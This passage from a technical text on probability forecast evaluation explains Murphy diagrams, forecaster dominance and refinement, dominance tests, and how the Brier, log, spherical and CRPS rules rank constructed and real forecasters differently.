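Proper scoring rules can disagree about two forecasters even when both are calibrated. The forecasters in the earlier examples were all overconfident or underconfident, but Carol and Dan are both calibrated and differ in where their information is useful. Under the Brier score, the users who do better with Dan add 0.015 to Carol's loss relative to his, and those in the middle subtract 0.025, so her total loss is 0.010 lower. Under the log score, the same two amounts are 0.100 and 0.052, so her total loss is 0.048 higher.

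Dan's lead under the log score is fragile. If one of the 300 events he gave a probability of 0 had happened, his Brier score would have risen from 0.100 to about 0.101, but his log score would have been infinite. On the diagram, his curve would start at 0.001 instead of 0, and users with thresholds below about 0.003 would do better with Carol.

### Reading a Murphy diagram

The height of a curve at θ = 0.5 is half the proportion of wrong calls, and the area under the curve is half the Brier score. Other proper scores are weighted areas. The log score, for example, gives more weight to heights near θ = 0 and θ = 1. Some papers, such as *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, double the elementary scores, so the area is the full Brier score and the height at 0.5 is the full error rate.

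A curve normally falls to zero at both ends. A user with a threshold near 0 acts almost every time and loses very little from each false alarm, while a user with a threshold near 1 hardly ever acts and loses very little from each miss. The curve starts above zero on the left if the forecaster gave a probability of 0 to something that happened, and ends above zero on the right if the forecaster gave a probability of 1 to something that did not.

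A useful baseline is the curve of a forecaster who always states π, the overall frequency of the event. It rises as (1 − π)θ up to θ = π and then falls as π(1 − θ), forming a tent with its peak at π. Users would do better to ignore a forecaster at thresholds where the forecaster's curve is above the tent, and they gain nothing from the forecasts where the curve touches it. Carol's curve coincides with the tent below 0.1 and above 0.9, so a user with a threshold of 0.05 would act on every question with or without her forecasts.

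Murphy's own *value diagram* plots the gap between the tent and the forecaster's curve, so higher is better. His *expense diagram* plots what users spend, including the cost of protection they would have bought even with perfect foresight.

A jump in a forecaster's curve is a sign of miscalibration. Suppose the forecaster states a probability x on a share s of the questions, and the event happens on a proportion p of those. As the threshold rises past x, users stop acting on these forecasts. The contribution of these questions to the average loss changes from s(1 − p)x to sp(1 − x), a jump of s(p − x). The curve jumps up if x was too low and down if it was too high. For the forecaster who said 0.80 about events that happened 90% of the time, the curve jumps from 0.08 to 0.18 at θ = 0.80. Carol's and Dan's curves have corners but no jumps.

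### If the curves cross, some strictly proper rules disagree

Elementary scores are proper but not strictly proper. Strictly proper rules can also disagree. Whenever two curves cross, one strictly proper rule favours the first forecaster and another favours the second.

Take the Brier score, which prefers Carol to Dan by 0.010. Now add an extra weight of 10 to the thresholds between 0.05 and 0.10, where Dan's curve is lower by 0.3θ. The addition changes the comparison by

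10 × ∫ 0.3θ dθ, from 0.05 to 0.10, = 0.01125,

so Dan is now ahead by 0.00125. The new rule is strictly proper because every interval of thresholds still has some weight.

The same construction works for any pair of crossing curves. Each curve is a straight line between neighbouring stated probabilities, so a forecaster who is ahead at one threshold is also ahead over a short interval just above it. Under the Brier score, the gap between two forecasters is never more than 1. Each unit of weight added to the short interval adds the same amount to the advantage of the forecaster who is ahead there, so enough added weight will overcome any gap.

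If A's curve is never higher than B's and is lower somewhere, it is lower over a whole interval. Every strictly proper rule gives that interval some weight, so A scores strictly better than B under all of them, provided the scores are finite.

### A finite check

There are infinitely many thresholds θ between 0 and 1, but a record of real forecasts requires only a finite number of comparisons. As θ moves between two neighbouring stated probabilities, no user's action changes, so each forecaster's average is a straight line in θ, and so is the difference between the averages. That difference is largest and smallest at the ends of the interval, so only the ends need to be compared. Below the lowest probability that either forecaster stated, users act on everything, and above the highest they act on nothing, so the two forecasters tie in both ranges.

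Ehm and colleagues therefore compare the averages at each probability that either forecaster stated, and again just below each one. The earlier example, in which one forecaster always said 0.80 and the other always said 0.99, shows why the second comparison is needed. The first forecaster's loss minus the second's was 0.9 − θ for thresholds from 0.80 up to, but not including, 0.99. At θ = 0.80 the difference is 0.10. At θ = 0.99 it is 0, because a user acts only on forecasts *above* the threshold and so ignores both. Someone who checked only those two points would conclude that the forecaster who said 0.99 was dominant. But just below 0.99 the difference is −0.09, so the curves cross.

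Ehm and colleagues applied the check to ten artificial forecasters constructed by Merkle and Steyvers, each with probabilities for 21 events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 possible pairs. One of the ten had the lowest curve over a wide range of thresholds, but four others each had the strictly lowest curve at some other thresholds.

### Guarantees from information

In a few situations, theory guarantees dominance before anyone has seen a record. The simplest is when both forecasters err in the same direction on every question and one of them is always closer to the true probability, as in the earlier example of forecasts of 0.20 and 0.30 for an event with a true probability of 0.10. The forecasts can be too high on some questions and too low on others, as long as the better forecast is always between the worse one and the true probability.

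A second guarantee applies when one forecaster has more information than another. A forecaster is *ideal* for a body of information if the stated probability is always the true probability given that information. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) proved in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting* that if two forecasters are each ideal for their own information, and one has all of the other's information plus more, the better-informed one does at least as well under every proper score. Under a strictly proper score, they tie only if the extra information never changes the forecast.

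Suppose one meteorologist has a barometer, and another has the same barometer and a satellite picture. A user who follows the second could always disregard the picture and do what the first would have recommended. Acting on the ideal probability minimizes average loss given the available information, so at every threshold, using all the information can't lead to a higher average loss than disregarding part of it.

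Only the better-informed forecaster has to be ideal. According to Ehm and colleagues, Tsyplakov proved in 2014 that a forecaster who is ideal for some body of information dominates everyone who uses only that information, however they use it.

But knowing more is not enough without using it well. Ehm and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity that is the sum of two independent random parts, each with a standard normal distribution. The event is that the sum is at least 2, which happens about 8% of the time. They compare four forecasters:

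- The *perfect* forecaster sees the first part and states the correct probability.
- The *climatological* forecaster sees nothing and always states the overall frequency.
- The *unfocused* forecaster sees the first part but spoils the forecast by mixing in a random shift of 2 up or down.
- The *sign-reversed* forecaster sees the first part but takes a positive value for a negative one and vice versa.

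The perfect forecaster dominates the other three. The curves of the unfocused and climatological forecasters cross, so the climatological forecaster serves some users better, even though it uses no information about the particular case.

### Recalibration

If all we know is a forecaster's stated probability, the ideal forecast is how often the event happens when the forecaster states that probability. Replacing a miscalibrated forecaster's probabilities with these frequencies therefore produces a forecaster that dominates the original.

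The overconfident rain forecaster from the discussion of calibration is an example. On 40 days out of 100 the forecast was 0.8, and it rained on 24 of them. Replacing 0.8 with 0.6 affects only users with thresholds from 0.6 up to 0.8. With the original forecasts these users have 16 false alarms, and with the corrected ones they have 24 misses. The original average loss minus the corrected one is

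0.16θ − 0.24(1 − θ) = 0.4(θ − 0.6),

which is never negative in that range. With the Brier score's weight of 2, it integrates to 0.016, the miscalibration found earlier.

This guarantee holds when the corrections use the true frequencies, or when the forecasts are scored on the same record the evaluator used to calculate the corrections. A correction estimated from a few dozen old questions may make some forecasts on new questions worse.

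### Refinement

For calibrated forecasters, it is known exactly when one is better than another under every proper score. The answer comes from David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s on comparing statistical experiments, which *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) applied to forecasting.

Calibrated forecaster A is *at least as refined* as calibrated forecaster B if adding random noise to A's forecasts could produce calibrated forecasts that use each probability as often as B does. These forecasts don't have to match B's on each question. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) compares adding the noise to passing A's prediction through a noisy channel.

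To write this as a formula, let a(x) be the share of questions on which A says x, and b(y) the share on which B says y. The channel replaces a forecast of x with one of y with probability h(y|x). A is at least as refined as B if some channel satisfies, for every y,

Σ h(y|x) a(x) = b(y)

Σ h(y|x) x a(x) = y b(y),

where the sums run over x. The first condition makes the new forecasts as frequent as B's, and the second keeps them calibrated.

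A perfect forecaster, who gives 1 to every event that happens and 0 to every event that doesn't, is more refined than both Carol and Dan. Flipping a random 10% of the perfect forecasts between 0 and 1, then changing every 1 to 0.9 and every 0 to 0.1, gives forecasts like Carol's. Replacing a random 40% of the perfect forecasts with 0.5 gives forecasts like Dan's.

Noise can't turn Carol's forecasts into Dan's, though, because Dan has a group of 300 questions that all resolve yes, while only 90% of the 500 questions in Carol's best group do. Noise can't turn Dan's forecasts into Carol's either. The 500 questions most likely to resolve yes, based on Dan's forecasts alone, are the 300 on which he said 1 and any 200 of those on which he said 0.5. About 400 of these would resolve yes, or only 80%, compared with 90% of Carol's 500.

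### Why refinement and dominance coincide

Take a calibrated forecaster, and start with a user who acts on every question. The average loss is (1 − π)θ, the left side of the tent. Now let the user hold back whenever the forecast x is below θ. Acting on such a forecast costs (1 − x)θ on average and holding back costs x(1 − θ), so each time the user saves θ − x. Hence

height of the curve at θ = (1 − π)θ − average of (θ − x, or 0 if x is above θ).

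For Carol at θ = 0.5, this is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05. For Dan it is 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.10.

Two forecasters facing the same questions have the same π, so the one with the larger average saving at every threshold has the lower curve. DeGroot and Fienberg list this condition, written as an area under the distribution of forecasts, among the tests for refinement. So one calibrated forecaster dominates another exactly when it is at least as refined. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* adds a third equivalent condition, that the forecaster's ROC curve is nowhere below the other's. An ROC curve plots the share of events a user catches against the share of non-events that cause false alarms, as the threshold varies.

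Roughly, the more refined forecaster spreads the forecasts further towards 0 and 1. A is more refined than B exactly when the average of c(x) over the forecasts x is at least as high for A as for B, for every convex function c (one whose graph curves upwards). Each strictly proper rule uses one such function to measure spread. The Brier score's measure amounts to the variance of the forecasts, which is 0.16 for Carol and 0.15 for Dan. The log score's measure weights forecasts very close to 0 or 1 more heavily, so Dan comes out ahead under that rule.

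Blackwell's related concept of *sufficiency* also applies to uncalibrated forecasters. A is sufficient for B if noise can turn A's forecasts into ones distributed like B's, both when the event happens and when it doesn't. For calibrated forecasters, sufficiency is the same as refinement. For uncalibrated ones, it describes the information a user could extract from the forecasts, not how good they are at face value. For example, Savage's perfect fool is sufficient for every other forecaster despite scoring terribly.

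Dominance also applies only to choosing one forecaster over another, so a dominated forecaster may still be worth consulting as a second opinion. DeGroot describes two calibrated experts whose forecasts are always 0.25 or 0.75. Neither is very informative alone, but anyone who hears both can tell with certainty whether the event will happen, because it depends on whether the two agree.

### Why dominance is uncommon

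Real forecasters seldom meet the conditions for these guarantees. Ehm and colleagues, citing the economist Andrew Patton, say the main difficulties are that forecasts are hardly ever ideal and that one forecaster's information seldom includes all of the other's. For example, two statistical models fitted to the same data may be wrong in different ways, and analysts who read different reports each know something the other doesn't.

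*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* gives an example that shows the second difficulty on its own. On each question, the event's true probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first forecaster knows and reports the true probability when it is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and otherwise says 0.5. The second knows and reports it when it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and otherwise says 0.125 or 0.875, whichever is nearer to the true probability. Both are calibrated and make ideal use of what they know.

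For a user with a threshold below 0.25 or above 0.75, the first forecaster's forecasts are as useful as the true probabilities, because a forecast of 0.5 in place of, say, 0.4 never changes this user's action. The same is true of the second forecaster's forecasts for a user with a threshold between 0.25 and 0.75, because their errors never change that user's action. The curves cross at 0.25 and 0.75, as Carol's and Dan's do.

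The second forecaster, however, has both the lower expected Brier score (0.169 against 0.177) and the lower expected log score (0.514 against 0.521). Users with thresholds near 0 or 1 would still be better off with the first forecaster, so agreement between two or three popular rules doesn't establish dominance.

### Sampling error

In a finite record, one curve may lie below another by luck. Researchers usually show this uncertainty by plotting the difference between the two curves with a confidence band. At each threshold, Ehm and colleagues calculate the average difference in elementary scores and its standard error, allowing for errors in successive periods to be related. The band covers roughly two standard errors on either side of the average difference.

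Such bands are *pointwise*. At each threshold, the band has a 95% chance of covering the true difference, but it is less likely to cover the entire true curve. Someone who scans the diagram for a threshold where the band excludes zero has many chances to find one by accident.

The effective sample at a given threshold is also smaller than the total number of questions. Two forecasts get different elementary scores only if the threshold lies between them. At a threshold of 0.02, for example, the forecasters get the same score on every question where both forecasts are above 0.02. A record of several hundred questions may contain only a handful that distinguish the forecasters at that threshold.

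A formal test has to deal with all the thresholds at once. Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017), in *Murphy Diagrams*, test the hypothesis that A dominates B in two stages. They first run a separate one-sided test at each point on a grid of thresholds, looking for places where B does better. They then adjust the results for the number of tests, so that the chance of even one false alarm stays at the chosen level. They designed the procedure for forecasts of how much a bank would lose on its worst days, but it also suits forecasts of yes-or-no events.

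Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, use a single measure for the whole diagram. Their test of whether A dominates B has three steps:

1. Plot A's average elementary score minus B's, and measure the area where this difference is above zero. If A dominates in the record, the area is zero.
2. Toss a coin for each question, swap the two forecasters' labels if it comes up heads, and measure the area again. Repeat this many times.
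3. Reject dominance if the original area is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

If the forecasters were equally good, swapping their labels should make no systematic difference, so the shuffled records show how large the area can get by chance.

Ehm and Krüger showed that, in large samples, the method gives a valid test of whether two forecasters are equally good at every threshold. When the method is used to test whether one forecaster dominates the other, its validity depends on an inequality about normal distributions that they conjectured but could not prove in general. In simulations with 200 observations, the test wrongly rejected dominance about 5% of the time when the forecasters were equally good, as intended, and less often when the supposedly dominant one was better.

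One application of the dominance test compared a survey of professional forecasters with a simple statistical model on forecasts of US recessions for 186 quarters. The hypothesis that the model dominates the survey had a p-value of 0.010, or 0.002 in a version of the test that gives more weight to large differences. The reverse hypothesis, that the survey dominates the model, had a p-value of about 0.99 in both versions.

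The second result shows only that the record contains no evidence against the survey's dominance, so the test is worth running in both directions. If it rejects both hypotheses, that is good evidence that the true curves cross. If it rejects neither, the record is too short or the forecasters are too similar to tell.

### Three or more outcomes

All of this depends on having only two outcomes. A football match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win, so a forecast for it consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. We can picture it as a point in a triangle rather than on a line, and no diagram with a single threshold covers every proper score.

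With two outcomes, each proper score corresponds to a convex curve, and any such curve is a sum or average of simple curves, each with a single bend at its threshold θ. With three outcomes, the curve becomes a surface over the triangle of possible forecasts, and the bends become creases, which can meet.

Suppose a gambler must back one of the three results. The best choice divides the triangle into three regions whose borders meet at a point inside it. A choice between two actions divides the triangle along one straight line that runs all the way across, and no sum of such choices can produce three borders that stop where they meet. The gambler's decision is therefore a new building block, unlike the orchard owner's choice among three actions, which split into two thresholds.

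Ehm and colleagues cite theorems by Johansen (1974) and Bronshtein (1978) which imply that, with three or more outcomes, a single such building block can come as close as you like to any proper score. Checking every building block would therefore be no easier than checking every proper score.

An evaluator can still group the outcomes into yes-or-no questions, such as home win or not, and draw a Murphy diagram for each. If the curves cross in any diagram, neither forecaster dominates. But if one forecaster is at least as good in every diagram, the evaluator can't conclude that it dominates overall. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that a calibrated forecaster who is more refined over all the outcomes is at least as refined for every grouping, but they could not find conditions on the yes-or-no groupings that would guarantee refinement overall. They mention linear programming as a way to search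 directly for a noisy channel from one calibrated forecaster to the other in a particular pair.

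## Constructed forecasters: which errors each rule punishes most

Since dominance is uncommon, it helps to know which errors each rule penalizes lightly. Researchers have studied this by constructing forecasters with exactly known errors and working out how each rule ranks them.

### Equal errors in opposite directions

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) follows Savage's suggestion to study how forecasters fall short of the ideal. It starts with a simple case in which an event has a probability q above one half. One forecaster reports q + γ, which is overconfident, and another reports q − γ, which is too cautious.

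The Brier score can't separate them, because each has an extra expected loss of γ². Under the log score, the overconfident forecaster's expected loss minus the cautious one's is

D(γ) = q ln((q − γ)/(q + γ)) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q + γ)/(1 − q − γ)).

This is zero when γ = 0, and its slope is

2γ²(q² − (1 − q)²) / ((q² − γ²)((1 − q)² − γ²)).

The slope is positive for any γ between 0 and 1 − q, so D is positive too, and the cautious forecaster always gets the better log score.

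The spherical score does the opposite. Its expected loss depends on the angle between the forecast vector and the true one, and Machete shows that the cosine of this angle falls at a rate proportional to γ divided by the cube of the forecast vector's length. Overconfident forecasts have longer vectors, so their angle grows more slowly. These are the expected losses when q = 0.8 and γ = 0.1:

| Rule | Truth (0.8) | Cautious (0.7) | Overconfident (0.9) | Better of the two |
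|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.160 | 0.170 | 0.170 | Tie |
| Log | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.545 | Cautious |
| Spherical | 0.175 | 0.186 | 0.183 | Overconfident |

The weight functions lead to the same result, because the log score gives more weight to the range from 0.8 to 0.9 than to the range from 0.7 to 0.8, and the spherical score gives it less.

The log score penalises caution less than overconfidence, so a cautious forecast can score better even when its error is larger. A forecast of 0.67 gets a better log score than one of 0.9, although 0.67 is further from the true probability and has a worse Brier score. Machete proves that there is always a break-even point, beyond which the cautious forecast's error is large enough to give it the worse log score.

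If two forecasters are both too cautious, the log score prefers the less cautious one, as any strictly proper rule must, so it does not always reward vagueness. "Cautious" here only means closer to one half, and a more cautious forecast can still be on the wrong side of one half. If an event has a probability of 0.55, the log score prefers a forecast of 0.15 to one of 0.95, even though the event is more likely than not.

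### Rare events

For an event with a probability below one half, the cautious mistake is to overstate the probability. Machete therefore suggests the log score for UK drought forecasts, because water companies might not restrict use if the stated probability were too low. He suggests the spherical score for forecasts of extreme inflation, because an exaggerated probability could start a rush to buy before prices rise.

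The Brier score's indifference means that a forecast of 0 for a very rare event gets a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, using a true probability of 0.001, similar to estimates for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in Italy in the days before one struck. At that probability, the Brier score ranks a forecaster who says such an earthquake is impossible above one who says 0.003. The log score gives the first forecaster an infinite expected loss.

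But the higher of two equally wrong forecasts for a rare event does not always get the better log score, because the result depends on whether error is measured by difference or by ratio. Suppose the true probability is 0.10. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.15 are equally far from it by difference, and 0.15 scores better, with an extra loss of 0.011 against 0.021. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.20 are equally far from it by ratio, since one halves the probability and the other doubles it. In this case 0.05 scores better, with an extra loss of 0.021 against 0.037.

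### Ideal, Under, Over and Jitter

An experiment in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* includes both halving and doubling. In each trial, a computer drew a probability p between 0 and 0.5, usually a low one, and then decided at random, with probability p, whether the event happened. Events happened in one trial out of eight on average. Four forecasters faced the same ten million trials:

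- *Ideal* states p.
- *Under* states p/2.
- *Over* states 2p.
- *Jitter* states p plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and replaces any negative result with 0.

Under and Over rank the trials correctly by risk, so a user who knew how each one distorts p could recover it exactly. Jitter is closer to calibrated but has lost information.

The Brier scores below are the experiment's, and the log scores follow from its design.

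| Forecaster | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.100 | 0.333 |
| Under | 0.106 | 0.361 |
| Jitter | 0.108 | infinite |
| Over | 0.125 | 0.396 |

Jitter does better than Over on the Brier score but worse on the log score. About 19% of Jitter's forecasts are exactly 0, and the event happens after roughly one in twenty of those, so its log score would probably become infinite within a few hundred trials.

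Ideal dominates the other three, as theory guarantees, but the curves of those three cross on the Murphy diagram. *A User-Focused Approach* notes that a rule focused on thresholds around 0.20 would rank Jitter above Under and Over. Calculating the average elementary scores from the design gives the full pattern. Over is the best of the faulty forecasters for thresholds below about 0.16, Jitter is best from there to about 0.24, and Under is best above that, though it only ties with Ideal from 0.5 upwards. The table shows how much each one adds to Ideal's average elementary score:

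| Threshold | Under | Over | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.007 |

A user with a threshold of 0.30 who relies on Under never acts, because Under's forecasts never exceed 0.25. This does little harm, since p is above 0.30 in only about 6% of trials. If the same user relies on Over, they act whenever p is above 0.15 and have many false alarms.

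An example like this proves that reversals can happen and shows which way a particular fault pushes the ranking. It can't show how often they happen, because the designers chose the faults and their sizes. With half as much noise, for instance, Jitter would have had a better Brier score than Under. Patton's *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* gives some reason to expect reversals in practice. It adds a third obstacle to dominance, estimation from limited data, to the two already described, and shows that any of the three generally makes rankings sensitive to the choice of rule. Measuring how often these obstacles change a ranking requires real records.

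### Forecasts of a quantity

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, rather than a yes-or-no event. The forecaster then gives a density, a curve whose area over any range is the probability that the quantity falls there. The log and spherical scores still work with densities in place of probabilities, and the Brier score's counterpart is the *quadratic score*. Another popular rule, the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), calculates the Brier score for the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most x, then integrates that score over all x.

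Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, compared two forecasters of a quantity that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both get the mean right. One multiplies the standard deviation by some factor, and the other divides it by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the extra expected losses compared with the true distribution are:

| Rule | Too wide (standard deviation 2) | Too narrow (standard deviation 0.5) | Better |
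|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.318 | 0.807 | Wide |
| Quadratic | 0.066 | 0.133 | Wide |
| Spherical | 0.056 | 0.056 | Tie |
| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 | Narrow |

This seems to contradict Machete, who found that the spherical score ranks the less uncertain forecaster higher, while the quadratic score and CRPS rank the two equally. Again, the two papers define equal errors differently. One of Machete's forecasters adds an amount to the true density and the other subtracts the same amount, while Du's multiply and divide its width. Du warns against reading the example as a general rule about wide and narrow forecasts.

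Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved how far the pattern extends. For errors of width, CRPS prefers the narrow forecast whatever the shape of the distribution, the quadratic score prefers the wide one, and the spherical score is indifferent. Their argument for CRPS is short:

1. The extra loss is the same if the forecast and the truth trade places. Forecasting a width of 2 when the truth is 1 therefore costs as much as forecasting 1 when the truth is 2.
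2. The second case is the same as forecasting 0.5 when the truth is 1, but with every value doubled.
3. Doubling every value doubles the CRPS, so the wide forecast has exactly twice the extra loss of the narrow one.

Doubling every value halves the quadratic score's extra loss, so that score ranks the two forecasts in the opposite order. The argument fails for the log score, because its extra loss changes when the forecast and the truth are swapped. Under the log score, the wide forecast does better for normal, exponential and several other common distributions, but the narrow one does better for the inverse gamma family.

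Buchweitz and colleagues also checked the pattern on 30 climate models' simulations of summer temperature extremes. They first shifted each simulated distribution to the observed mean. When they rescaled the distributions that were too wide so that they were too narrow by the same factor, the average extra loss under CRPS fell for all 30 models. When they rescaled the ones that were too narrow so that they were too wide by the same factor, the average extra loss under the log score fell for all 30.

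The same scaling property affects comparisons across tasks of different sizes. Suppose one forecaster is better at predicting a corner shop's sales, and another is better by the same proportion at predicting a supermarket's. In an example of this form, Buchweitz and colleagues show that the log score ranks the two equally, CRPS ranks the one who is better on the larger scale first, and the quadratic score ranks the other first.

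Even closely related rules can disagree. The energy score generalises CRPS by raising distances to a power β, and β = 1 gives CRPS. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) constructs an example in which one model is best only when β is below about 1.

Proper scoring rules agree when theory fixes the order of the forecasters in advance. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) simulated five forecasters predicting the time until an event. Three made ideal use of increasing amounts of information. The other two had as much information as the best of these, but one was systematically pessimistic and the other optimistic. CRPS and the log score ranked the forecasters in the order theory requires, while an improper rule ranked the pessimist first.

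### Local and nonlocal rules

A scoring rule is *local* if the score depends only on the probability, or density, that the forecaster gave to what happened. With two outcomes, every rule is local, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other. With three or more, the log score is essentially the only local proper rule. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) credits this result to Bernardo in 1979.

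Suppose one forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 to a home win, a draw and an away win, and another assigns 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The home team wins. The log score ranks the first forecaster higher because it gave the home win a higher probability. The Brier score, which adds the squared errors for all three outcomes, ranks the second higher (0.41 against 0.50, where lower is better) because the first put 0.50 on a single wrong outcome, while the second split its remaining probability between two.

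Du found similar cases for forecasts of a quantity. Suppose two forecasts are normal distributions with mean 0, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 5. If the outcome is 1.3, the first forecast gave it more than twice the density that the second did, but the second gets the better spherical score. Under CRPS, a forecast with two equal humps and a gap between them gets its best score when the outcome lands in the middle of the gap, where the forecast put almost no probability. These cases don't conflict with propriety, which concerns only average scores.

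Nonlocal rules can also rank forecasts differently when the forecast variable is transformed. Wind power depends on the cube of wind speed, so a forecast of speed is also a forecast of power. Du compared two forecasts of wind speed under CRPS, and one scored better for speeds below 11.5 while the other scored better for speeds above it. When Du scored the same forecasts as predictions of the cube, the switch came at about 11.9. Between those speeds, which forecaster scores better depends on whether the evaluator scores speed or power.

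Cubing wind speeds stretches the upper end of the scale. The step from 1 to 2 becomes 7 units and the step from 11 to 12 becomes 397, so CRPS gives far more weight to errors about strong winds. Cubing doesn't change the difference between the forecasters' log scores, because it multiplies both their densities at the outcome by the same factor.

Forecasts of yes-or-no events don't have this problem under any rule. The wind speed is above 12 exactly when its cube is above 1,728, so both questions have the same probability and the same answer.

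## Records of human and statistical forecasters re-scored under many rules

For a long time, researchers who scored real forecasts under several proper rules reported that the choice of rule made little difference. In 1970 Staël von Holstein concluded from experiments with stock-price and weather forecasts that different rules "lead to essentially the same rankings of the assessors", at least for average scores. A year later Winkler reported similar rankings for forecasts of American football games. Both compared only the Brier, log and spherical scores.

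### Exams graded in probabilities

Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, tested this belief on five years of midterm exams from a decision analysis course at Stanford. For each of 15 questions, students gave a probability to each of four possible answers. The course graded them with the log score, and Bickel calculated how the 1,030 students would have ranked under the quadratic and spherical rules. He also recalculated the correlations from Staël von Holstein's weather experiment. A rank correlation of 1 means two rules put everyone in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

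| Rules compared | Weather experiment (30 people) | Stanford exam totals (1,030 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier and log | 0.876 | 0.991 |
| Spherical and log | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Brier and spherical | 0.982 | 0.997 |

These correlations are high, but an individual's rank can still change a lot. In the weather experiment, one of the 30 people gained 15 places when the spherical score replaced the log score, and another lost 9. On one Stanford exam question, a tenth of the students would have dropped in rank by at least 21% of the class size if the Brier score had replaced the log score.

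The students' exam totals may have agreed so well partly because of how the course graded them. The risk of an infinite loss gave students a strong reason to avoid extreme forecasts, where the log score differs most from the others. The people in the weather experiment received feedback based on the Brier score, which carries no such risk.

Bickel says the ranks change because the Brier and spherical scores are not local, which matters only when there are three or more outcomes. In his simulations of single questions, the correlations for two outcomes are exactly 1. But that result doesn't extend to averages over many yes-or-no questions, as Carol and Dan showed, and most forecasting records are such averages.

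### Ten forecasters and 21 world events

Merkle and Steyvers studied averages of this kind in 2013, using forecasts that members of the public had made on a website about world events, such as changes of national leader and new conflicts. More than 1,000 people had forecast over 200 problems, but each chose which problems to answer, so few people had answered many of the same ones. Merkle and Steyvers found ten people who had answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions, and ranked these forecasters under the Brier score, the log score and the beta-family rule with α = 9 and β = 3. Average losses are in parentheses.

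| Forecaster | Brier | Log | Beta (α = 9, β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1st (0.09) | 3rd (0.61) | 2nd (0.05) |
| 9 | 2nd (0.15) | 5th (0.78) | 4th (0.06) |
| 1 | 3rd (0.16) | 10th (1.08) | 3rd (0.05) |
| 5 | 4th (0.17) | 1st (0.49) | 5th (0.07) |
| 6 | 5th (0.20) | 9th (1.00) | 6th (0.10) |
| 7 | 6th (0.20) | 2nd (0.58) | 1st (0.04) |
| 8 | 7th (0.21) | 8th (0.99) | 7th (0.11) |
| 2 | 8th (0.23) | 4th (0.70) | 8th (0.12) |
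| 4 | 9th (0.31) | 7th (0.94) | 9th (0.15) |
| 10 | 10th (0.31) | 6th (0.87) | 10th (0.16) |

The rank correlation between the Brier and log scores is only 0.15. Forecaster 1 falls from 3rd to last, and four others move by four places. The beta rule's ranking correlates more strongly with the Brier ranking (0.81) than with the log ranking (0.31), but the forecaster it ranks first is only 6th under Brier.

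Merkle and Steyvers could not share the original forecasts, so they published artificial ones with similar properties, which give the same rankings under the Brier and log scores. In the artificial data, only three of the 21 events happen, and forecaster 1 gave two of them a probability of 0. Those two questions account for more than four-fifths of forecaster 1's total log loss.

To avoid infinite log losses, Merkle and Steyvers replaced every 0 with 0.0001 and every 1 with 0.9999. Without this step, five of the ten artificial forecasters would have tied for last place with infinite losses. The choice of 0.0001 is a form of clipping, and it has a large effect on the result. Re-scoring the artificial forecasts with other limits gives:

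| Value that replaces 0 | Rank correlation of Brier and log | Forecaster 1's rank under log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.15 | 10th |
| 0.001 | 0.59 | 6th |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 5th |

The correlation of 0.15 therefore results mostly from how heavily the evaluator chose to punish a few claims of certainty. With a limit of 0.01, the correlation is close to the one in the 1970 weather experiment. Forecaster 1 made two very bad forecasts, and someone who relied on them might well have wanted a severe penalty, but the data can't determine whether it should be 4.6 or 9.2.

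The beta rule ranks artificial forecaster 7 first for a different reason. The rule puts about 82% of its weight on thresholds above 0.64, and forecaster 7 never gives a probability higher than that. A user with such a threshold who follows forecaster 7 never acts, and so misses all three events but has no false alarms. Misses carry little penalty at high thresholds, so this is enough for first place. Answering 0 to all 21 questions would have scored even better under this rule, but would have led to an infinite loss under the log score.

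Ehm and colleagues found only three cases of dominance among the 45 pairs of artificial forecasters: 3 over 6, 3 over 8 and 5 over 10. In every column of the table, 3 is likewise ahead of 6 and 8, and 5 is ahead of 10. Forecaster 3 leads over a wide range of thresholds, but forecaster 9 is the sole leader from 0.02 to 0.04. Even forecaster 10, which is last under the Brier score, ties for the lead at thresholds of 0.91 and above, again because a user with such a threshold would never act on the forecasts.

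### The average forecast against the crowd

The average of many people's forecasts is usually better than most of the individual forecasts, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds. Merkle and Steyvers asked whether this finding depends on the scoring rule. For each of the 624 people on the site who had answered at least eight problems, they compared the person's forecasts with the average forecasts on the problems that person had chosen.

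Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of the 624 people, or 83%. Under a beta rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, it beat only 333, or 53% (95% confidence interval 49% to 57%). With so many people, this drop is hard to attribute to chance.

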